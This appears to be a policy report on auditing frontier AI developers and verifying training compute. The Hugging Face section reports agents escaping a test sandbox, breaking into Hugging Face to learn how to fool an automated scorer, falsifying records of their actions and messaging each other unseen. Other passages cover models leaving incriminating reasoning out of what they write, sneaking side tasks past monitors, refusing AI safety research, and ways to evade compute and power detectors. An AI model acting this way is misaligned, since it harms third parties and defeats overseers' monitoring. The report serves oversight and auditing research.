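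Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the EU AI Act with the California and New York laws as mainly requiring developers to assess and disclose their own risks. That fairly describes the developers' duties, but Article 92 of the Act also gives the European Commission unusually strong powers. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model and its source code. It may use these powers if a developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel.

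This is the third task, and the developer does not choose the examiner. Its deterrent effect will depend on how often the Commission uses it. Developers know only that an evaluation is possible, unlike the Indonesian villages that knew they would be audited.

### National proposals in the United States

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. It sets out four layers of control: the company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator checks whether the controls work, and an independent board committee oversees the results. Auditing whether controls work could go further than checking compliance, because a control may fail to detect a dangerous model even when staff follow it perfectly.

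But the accord does not commit the companies to that much work. National Law Review points out that it sets no qualifications for auditors, no testing methods and no duty to publish the results. A company could keep its promise with a very light audit, and readers would have to rely on the company's account of what the auditor found. The accord does suggest that turning these steps into law over time may make sense.

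The FRONTIER Act, a bill sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, an independent organisation would have to determine that a developer's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill. If Congress left it to the auditor to decide what level of risk is acceptable, developers would have a strong reason to look for one with a high tolerance for risk.

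The bill had not become law by the autumn of 2026. In September, Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House, called for a committee vote, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. In the same article, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objects to compulsory audits because he expects organisations to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. That is plausible, but a developer can also do the minimum in a voluntary audit, or skip it.

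A federal law might also replace part of the state system. Illinois would let developers comply with a federal rule instead of its own Act, but only if that rule required equivalent independent audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting. The federal audit would cover incident reporting, which the Illinois audit does not.

### California's November recommendations

California's expert group has proposed a way to combine all three tasks. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the group's recommendations on November 18. The state would set minimum safety standards, so developers would no longer write all the rules that auditors judge them by. Independent organisations would test models and verify compliance throughout training, development and deployment.

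The verifiers would need a licence and would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would close the largest gap in the Illinois law. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts want the state to consider assigning verifiers to developers, as the Gujarat reform assigned pollution auditors. Developers would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. That figure would be new, but the public would not learn from it how much compute went into training any particular model.

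None of this is binding without legislation. State legislators were due to return on December 7, 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on a bill when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

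## Outside reviews of AI developers so far

The first compulsory audits of frontier developers are due in 2028, so the reviews published so far were voluntary for the developers. The most detailed come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its standard policy is to take no payment from a developer for an independent assessment, though it accepts free use of the developer's models. METR describes in each review what it saw and how long it had, so outsiders can judge the reviews much as they would an audit.

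| What METR reviewed | Time | What the developer opened | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | August 20 to October 28, 2025 | Full report, internal review, some test data, written answers, one interview | Could check the text for secrets; asked for no changes |
| Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | February 11 to March 4, 2026 | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could veto the review; METR reworded one point |
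| Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not automate research | March 6 to April 27, 2026 | Unpublished supplement, survey questions, earlier answers | Could veto the review; asked for no redactions |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident | Six days on site, July 29 to August 16, 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, talks with nine researchers | Could redact anything that was not public |

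### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic argued that Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the data used to train future models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company described this work as practice for duties it might later take on under its own safety framework. Anthropic made the case and METR judged it, an arrangement INTOSAI would call attestation.

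METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that no training had quietly reduced the model's abilities in the areas under test. Another assumption concerned the reasoning that models like Opus 4 write out before they answer, which Anthropic partly relied on to catch a model with harmful aims. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

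This is the clearest case of a developer changing a safety claim because of an outsider's question. Anthropic made the correction before publication, so readers know about it only because METR described it, much as the Rechnungshof lists what Austrian parties had to correct. METR's drafts also show a broader improvement. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new.

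METR could check much less of what Anthropic told it about its own conduct. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview is weak evidence. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing effort behind its models had grown. The public cannot read the answers to the list.

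#### A survey of 16 employees

Both of METR's 2026 reviews dealt with an internal survey that Anthropic used to argue that Opus 4.6 had limited abilities. The company asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. It reported that none of them thought so, although three had initially said it was likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic had disclosed the initial answers in the model's system card, but METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the summary somewhat overstated the result.

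METR incorrectly wrote in that review that all five had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. During the next review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was 15 negative answers and one missing answer, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

METR had therefore repeated a misstatement in its first review and caught it in the second. Even then, it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. A financial auditor who compared the total with the 16 individual answers would probably have noticed the gap in the first review.

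The wording of the question was a bigger problem than the missing answer. The lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at zero, so even 16 negative answers could not show that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%. It also thought the survey's title and wording might have nudged employees towards the answer that suited the company.

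METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately show that the risk from automated research was very low. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of such automation. A financial auditor would be in a similar position if a company's records were too poor to support its cash balance but the bank had confirmed it. Readers who hear only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss its criticism of the evidence.

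#### Corrections that METR expected

METR wrote two versions of each 2026 review, one of Anthropic's report as it stood and one that allowed for revisions. In the sabotage case, the revisions removed two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the revised version. METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to correct the claim about the survey. These expected corrections are weaker evidence than the 2025 correction, which Anthropic had already made when METR published its review.

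METR also learned of an error that probably made a model look more dangerous than it was. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The company then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower. METR published this and said it now thought other experiments in the report were slightly more likely to have unnoticed problems. An auditor who looks only for claims that flatter the client would miss such errors.

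Anthropic never used its right to veto the 2026 reviews. METR was free to say publicly that each review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if one had not been published. Still, a reviewer might soften a finding to avoid a veto without outsiders knowing. METR says that in future it wants to limit developers to redacting sensitive information.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR to examine the agents' behavior. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, did the work on OpenAI's premises. METR took no payment but used an estimated $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of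 agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and first supplied about 285 transcripts, which record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. After METR pointed out that these might be incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided more transcripts, for a total of about 1,300.

METR then tested whether its set of transcripts was complete. The agents had left messages for one another in a shared software store, so METR picked 100 at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because some transcripts had gaps, METR estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. This is the right way to look for omissions, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so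 the test would not reveal activity missing from both.

There was also too much material for people to read unaided in the time available. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. If each had only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to finish them. METR therefore had AI agents do most of the reading and checked samples of their work by hand. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed errors but no deliberate deception, and acknowledged that it might not have detected any, which is a serious weakness.

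#### How far the two accounts agree

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, August 26. Both reports name the same two models, attribute most of the activity to one of them, an unreleased research model, and say that unsolvable test questions led the agents to look for ways to cheat. By OpenAI's count, 22% of the questions had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the questions the agents discussed with one another.

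This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the accounts are not independent. METR relied on OpenAI's data and staff, and OpenAI drew on METR's work when writing its report. OpenAI also gave feedback on METR's draft before publication, and METR then made corrections and changed the emphasis and tone. METR did not see OpenAI's report in return, so it could not challenge anything in it.

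OpenAI's and METR's accounts differ most importantly on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to find or steal the solutions to the test. METR found that within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce passing answers, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. This difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would stop an agent from stealing them but not from tampering with its score.

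The reports also seem to disagree about whether the agents succeeded in falsifying records of their actions. METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both could be right if those logs are separate from the transcripts that METR read. Unless readers know whether they are separate, they cannot tell how far to trust OpenAI's monitoring.

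METR's investigation found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, not one or two as the public had previously believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

#### What METR was not asked to check

OpenAI chose the dates and questions for METR to investigate, and excluded its own response to the incident and its plans to prevent another one from the review. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's account of how it missed the early warnings. According to that account, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced it to agents that were using the software store to exchange messages. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. This admission is probably reliable because it embarrasses the company, but OpenAI may have left out other warnings.

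OpenAI also reported, based on its own preliminary experiments, that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Its customers may care about this claim more than any other in the report. METR thought one kind of safeguard, the filters for hacking requests, would probably have blocked many of the actions, but nobody had asked it to test this. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents.

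METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including which training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's remedies would work. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The six-day on-site review established much of what the agents had done, but not why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it.

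#### An unpaid reviewer can still lose access

METR was unusually open about the pressure it felt. It wrote that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern had influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted to her that they were careful so that companies would let them back in.

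DeAngelo's argument about fees also applies to access, because an evaluator that offends a developer may lose the access it needs to do its work. There are so few frontier developers that an evaluator shut out by one would lose a large share of its field. METR's refusal of payment removes one reason to be lenient, but the need to keep access remains.

### Testing by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models, so it does not depend on developers for its income. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 includes AISI's finding that earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially often in its tests. Anthropic reported that this had not been a significant obstacle in its own work and that the new model refused much less. Because outside testers use a model differently, they may notice problems that rarely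 affect the developer's staff.

METR questioned the reason for the improvement, then dropped its objection after Anthropic explained it privately. Readers know that METR was satisfied but cannot judge the explanation themselves. AISI's finding also concerned how a model behaves, which a tester can observe directly. AISI would need far more than access to the model to check how a developer trained it or responded to an alarm.

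### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Anthropic then said it would bring in staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess its models' behavior. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, according to CNBC (2026), although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

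Accenture is a large firm, so by DeAngelo's reasoning it has less to fear from losing one client than a small evaluator would. But a large consultancy may also hope to sell the same client other services. Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits that planned to test parts of the arrangement with their own money. METR had recently raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, but it had fewer than 50 full-time employees, so it would struggle to keep people inside several companies at once.

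OpenAI was further behind. In October it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce the details in the coming weeks.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI made that statement during a dispute about contact with evaluators. It had dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called violations of its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

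Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Both explanations could be true, because an employee might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something useful. The details matter less for future reviews than what the remaining employees believe. When METR wanted to test Anthropic's written answers in 2025, it had to ask employees. An evaluator could work inside OpenAI's offices and still learn little if the staff think they might lose their jobs for talking to it.

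A written rule could remove much of the doubt by listing which evaluators employees may speak to and what they may share without asking a manager. It would then be easier to tell whether an employee was dismissed for speaking to an evaluator or for leaking secrets.

### What a few voluntary reviews can show

METR classes an issue as critical if it would make METR disagree with a report's main conclusion. It found none in its three reviews of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic's conclusions may have been sound, but a developer that expected a critical finding might never have invited a reviewer. Three reviews are also too few to distinguish a strict reviewer from one that always agrees. A reviewer strict enough to reject one report in five would still accept three in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

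Outside reviewers have helped reveal specific errors in AI developers' reports. As with the Austrian party accounts, readers can see what the reviewer objected to and, in some cases, what changed. But nobody has measured how many errors remain in similar reports without an outside review, so we can't tell how much more accurate reviewed reports are.

Anthropic could make a better comparison possible with little extra effort. METR reviewed only one part of the February 2026 risk report and left out the sections on chemical and biological weapons. In future reports, Anthropic could choose at random which sections an evaluator reviews before publication. A second evaluator could later check a sample of claims from every section. If the reviewed sections consistently contained fewer errors, that would be good evidence that the reviews had made them more accurate, though a confident conclusion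 would require several reports.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required audits of one kind of AI since 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have the tools audited for bias and publish the results. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, New York State's public auditor, called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

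The Comptroller's staff checked the department's enforcement by repeating some of its work. Among 32 companies, the department had found one case of possible non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). If all 17 were real violations, the department had caught about 6% of them. The Comptroller also criticised how the department handled complaints. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department's reviews of the bias audits were inadequate and that it has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

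Even the Comptroller's count may be too low. If an employer uses a hiring tool without disclosing it and publishes no audit, applicants and the department may never learn that one was due. The finding also concerns only whether employers obeyed the law, not whether the bias audits they published were accurate.

The officials who enforce the Illinois law on frontier developers will have only a few large companies to watch, so a missing audit should be obvious. Recognising a poor audit will be harder, and New York City's department struggled with that too.

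## Whether an outsider can verify a compute figure

Training compute should be easier to audit than a safety claim because it is measured in an agreed unit. An estimate calculated from the model should also roughly match one calculated from the chips.

### Two calculations of the same number

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For each token of training text, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

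6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The calculation from the hardware is

chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Chips run below their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of peak speed they achieve in practice. If 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, run at 40% utilisation for 65 days (5.6 million seconds), they perform about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

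*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, checked the first formula on Llama 3.1 405B, whose details Meta has published. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation. The formula needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token, an outsider who knows only the total will overestimate its training compute tenfold.

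The hardware formula is most sensitive to utilisation, which is typically between 20% and 60% for language models. An auditor who knows only the chips and the days in the example can therefore only narrow the run's compute to between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Peak speed can also mislead, because a chip runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

The two results can also agree because both depend on the same reported token count. The usual measure of utilisation divides the tokens processed per second by the most that the chips could process with a model of that size. If a developer puts this measure into the hardware formula, the chips, speed and time cancel out and leave 6 × parameters × tokens, so the two figures match exactly even if the developer lied about the number of tokens. To make the comparison useful, the auditor needs a separate source for utilisation,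 such as the chips' activity logs.

### Which operations count

An auditor also needs a rule for which operations to count. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers that might cross the 10²⁵ threshold should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. The table shows how this applies to the activities that cause most of the disputes.

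| Activity | Counts towards the total? |
|---|---|
| Initial training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating training data that is not public, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Training a parent model that this model learns from (distillation) | No |
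| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Training other models whose parameters become part of this one | Yes |

Synthetic data, which is training data written by a model, is the hardest of these to audit. Erben and colleagues set out a case for not counting the compute used to generate it, since that compute does not adjust the new model's parameters directly and developers can reuse the data for other models. An auditor would also struggle to tell which texts in a dataset came from a model, or from which one, and the texts do not record how much compute was used to generate them. However, the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, and the Commission's rule follows the Act.

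Reinforcement learning causes a similar problem for the simple formula. The model writes many attempts at a task, and the developer trains it on the ones that score well. Suppose the model writes ten tokens for each one the developer keeps. Writing them takes 2 × 10 operations per parameter and learning from the kept token takes 6, or 26 in total. An auditor who applies the formula only to the kept tokens would find less than a quarter of the compute. This error matters more as developers use more compute for such methods. DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute after the initial training, according to an estimate cited by Erben and colleagues.

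Distillation lets a developer honestly report a low compute figure. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁶ FLOP on a large model and 8 × 10²⁴ on a smaller one that learns from the large one's outputs. Even if generating those outputs took another 10²⁴, the smaller model's total would be 9 × 10²⁴. This is just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵, although much of the smaller model's ability comes from a model far above that threshold.

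A failed run counts toward the compute figure only if the next run began from its parameters, so the auditor has to know whether the developer reused them.

Experts also disagree about merged models. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission's rule seems to give a total of 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute, giving 10²⁵, because combining existing models does not necessarily create new abilities. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this to hide compute, but knew of no evidence that any developer had done so.

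The European Commission lets developers use either formula and accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure if they document their assumptions. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, without breaking the counting rules. For an auditor, the 30% works like a materiality level, but it is too loose for a figure close to the threshold.

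### Who else knows the inputs

| Input | Who besides the developer could confirm it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Chip suppliers, cloud providers, or an inspector who counts them | The developer may also have rented chips elsewhere |
| Peak speed | The chip's manufacturer | It depends on the number format the developer used |
| Training time | Cloud providers, from billing records | The chips may have been doing something else |
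| Utilisation | Cloud providers, in part, from performance data | The data may not separate training from other work |
| Parameters | Anyone, if the developer publishes the model | For a closed model, only the developer knows |
| Training tokens | Usually nobody | The developer holds the only record |

The hardware inputs are therefore much easier to confirm than the model inputs. As with the bank balances at Wirecard, the auditor should ask the supplier or cloud provider directly instead of accepting copies from the developer. This confirmation is less reliable if the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company or depend on each other for business. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and their owners may not have to answer European regulators. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage developers to ask their cloud providers for this evidence.

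Power bills provide another check. If each chip in the example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the run would use about 35 gigawatt-hours. If the developer reported only half of the run, the bill would include about 17.5 gigawatt-hours more than the reported half needed, but the developer could say that it used the extra power to serve customers. An outsider can use the bill to calculate the most work the chips could have done, but can't tell from it what the work was.

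Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both calculations, and would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. But a developer that halved both its reported number of tokens and its reported number of days would pass this test, because both formulas would give half the true figure. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's own numbers cannot detect fraudulent reporting.

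### Estimates made without access

Most developers do not publish all of these inputs, so outsiders must guess some. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, is the best-known source of such estimates. Erben and colleagues, one of whom co-founded Epoch, applied both formulas to models in the database whose developers had disclosed enough information, and got similar results. They also cite earlier work in which researchers had to guess some inputs, and the two methods still gave estimates within a factor of two of each other.

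Two estimates that differ by a factor of two can still help sort models into large and small, but they cannot both meet the Commission's standard of being within 30% of the true figure. Even when the methods agree, both can be wrong. For a closed model, both estimates may rely on the same leak, and nobody outside the company has the true figure to compare them with. Testing the methods on models with published details may overstate their accuracy, because those models are probably the easiest to estimate. The AI Office can request developers' own figures, so it could calculate the average error of outside estimates and publish it without naming any model.

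Outsiders can also estimate a model's training compute from its performance. A language model's average error in predicting text falls fairly predictably as its training compute rises, so if a model performs much better than its reported compute would suggest, that is a good reason to start an audit. It is only weak evidence that the developer understated the compute, because the developer may instead have found a more efficient way to train.

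### Finding a run that nobody declared

A developer could report every declared run correctly and still leave one out. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of the chips in the example would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. If an auditor could account for 95% of this, the rest would be about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the EU threshold of 10²⁵. To rule out a hidden run at the threshold, the auditor would have to account for more than 99% of the chips' computation.

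An auditor who measures compute in FLOP cannot realistically rule out a hidden training run. If the auditor assumes 40% utilisation and the true figure was 42%, the fleet did 5% more work than the auditor thinks, and a hidden run of that size would fit within the measurement error. Counting chip-hours is better, because 100,000 chips have exactly 876 million chip-hours available in a 365-day year, whatever their utilisation.

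Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe this approach as compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier checks it, and the data centre must then show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A register for the example fleet might look like this.

| Use | Chip-hours, millions |
|---|---|
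| Serving customers | 480 |
| Declared training runs | 200 |
| Experiments | 120 |
| Idle or under repair | 32 |
| Unexplained | 44 |
| Total | 876 |

The example run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 25 million chip-hours, which is 19 million fewer than the unexplained line, so the run could be hidden there. It would also fit in the idle line, or a developer could hide it in the customer line by overstating customer use by about 5%. The auditor therefore has to confirm that the total includes every chip, and then test each line as well as the unexplained remainder.

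### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start counting chips immediately. The inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. A register tracking chips from the factory would show which ones the inspectors had not seen. In a more technical version, each chip would answer signals from servers around the world. The reply times would show roughly where the chip is, because a reply cannot travel faster than light. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

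Regulators could also require cloud providers to identify their largest customers, as banks must. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, the combined speed of 100,000 of the chips in the example. A developer could stay below such a threshold by splitting its work among several clusters. Scher and Thiergart think verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites.

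Whole data centres are harder to hide, though not impossible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, finds that outsiders could detect most facilities with at least 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 if the owner does not try to conceal them. Concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice. At the speed and utilisation in the example, 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in only 29 days.

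That estimate concerns countries that might cheat on a treaty. A company would find it harder to hide so many chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost $300 million, and its financial auditor and investors would probably notice. Renting them through another company would be less conspicuous.

Limiting what some of the chips can do would also make the accounting easier. Scher and Thiergart propose grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could send text answers to customers but not exchange data fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run. The auditor could then worry much less about the 480 million chip-hours in the largest line of the register. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, though the developer could no longer freely move those chips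 between serving and training.

### Re-running part of a training run

A verifier can test a declared training run by repeating short parts of it, because the same starting point and the same data produce almost the same result over a short stretch. Repeating the whole run would not work as a check, because two honestly reported runs that start from different random numbers end with different parameters.

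The developer saves the model's state at regular intervals during training and publishes a hash of each batch of records, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. The verifier then picks some stretches of training at random, gets the records for them from the developer, and repeats the calculations. The results must match within a small tolerance. Because the developer publishes the hashes before the verifier picks, it cannot fix only the records that the verifier will see.

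In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) built a working version and tested it on 2,700 training runs, including some with tampered training, corrupted data or invented records. The system wrongly rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of model. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cheating and false accusations, was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Statistics about the run were enough to catch some tampering, but invented records that copied the statistics of genuine training could be caught only by repeating the calculations.

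The chance of catching invented records follows the same arithmetic as sampling a list of donations. If a developer invented 10% of the stretches, a verifier who repeats 29 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one invented stretch. The repeats took less than 1.5 seconds per run, but the whole method used 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, mainly because the verifier also trained a model for comparison. The whole method would take at least 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the example run, so a practical audit would have to rely on the repeats alone. Repeating 1% of the example run would occupy all 16,000 chips for about 16 hours.

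Nguyen and colleagues used models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, around a million times smaller than the one in the example, so their error rates may not carry over. They also assumed that the verifier would not collude with the developer. *OVIG* (2026) describes a design in which a committee repeats the sampled stretches and decides by majority, which would make it harder for one dishonest verifier to corrupt the check.

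A developer that wants to stay below a compute threshold would leave training out of its records rather than invent it. The saved records can help expose this, because each stretch of training has to begin where the last one ended. If the developer removes half of the run, the model will seem to improve abruptly where the missing half was. A small random sample would probably miss a single jump, so the verifier should also repeat any stretch in which the model changed unusually fast. These checks would not reveal a separate run or further training after the last record.

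### Detecting training from electricity use

Training a model and serving customers draw power in different patterns, which an outsider can measure without trusting the developer's software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He built a detector from the current drawn while the chip was idle or answering requests. The detector raised an alarm whenever the pattern differed, so it needed no examples of forbidden training.

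In the test, Kimpson hid short periods of training among ordinary requests. The detector caught all 188 of the periods he could score, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The sensor only measures, so it does not slow the chip down.

One false alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but at the observed rate, an auditor monitoring 100,000 chips would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The auditor could ignore alarms from single chips, since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once. Nobody has yet tested the detector at that scale, and the model in the experiment had only 168 million parameters.

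The detector is also easy to sabotage while the verifier is recording the permitted work. Kimpson slipped 18 five-second samples of training (90 seconds in total) into the 340 samples that set the alarm level. The detector then missed one form of hidden training completely and raised no alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would not have noticed the problem. Testing the detector with openly declared training would not have revealed it either, because the detector still caught declared training. The verifier has to control what the chip is doing during the first recording, which requires more access than clamping on a sensor.

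Other detectors learn from examples of training instead. Kimpson cites two from 2026, one by Gargiulo and Kulp and one by Rahman and Tajdari, that identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy. Against the best disguises, their detection rates fell to 48% and 43%, although Gargiulo and Kulp restored theirs to at least 98% with a second test. Kimpson did not test his own detector against an operator who adjusted the disguise in response to it, so its perfect score may not hold against one who does.

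#### One meter for a whole data centre

A sensor on every chip would be expensive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies whether one meter for the whole building would be enough to detect training. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Serving customers doesn't produce such a steady rhythm. The training rhythm drifts as chips slow down or overheat, so the paper's method tracks it over time instead of looking for one fixed frequency.

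In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with false alarms in 1% of cases. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Of eight ways to hide training, only drastically varying the amount of work in each step succeeded. The best version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of runs hidden this way. In small training experiments, training an equally good model while hiding it this way took 93% to 267% more compute.

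These results come from a mathematical model of a data centre, not a real one. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that other work with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm. The method detects training but doesn't measure how many operations it uses. If it works in real data centres, auditors would mainly use it to confirm when each run began and ended. This would supply the time in the hardware formula and expose runs missing from the register.

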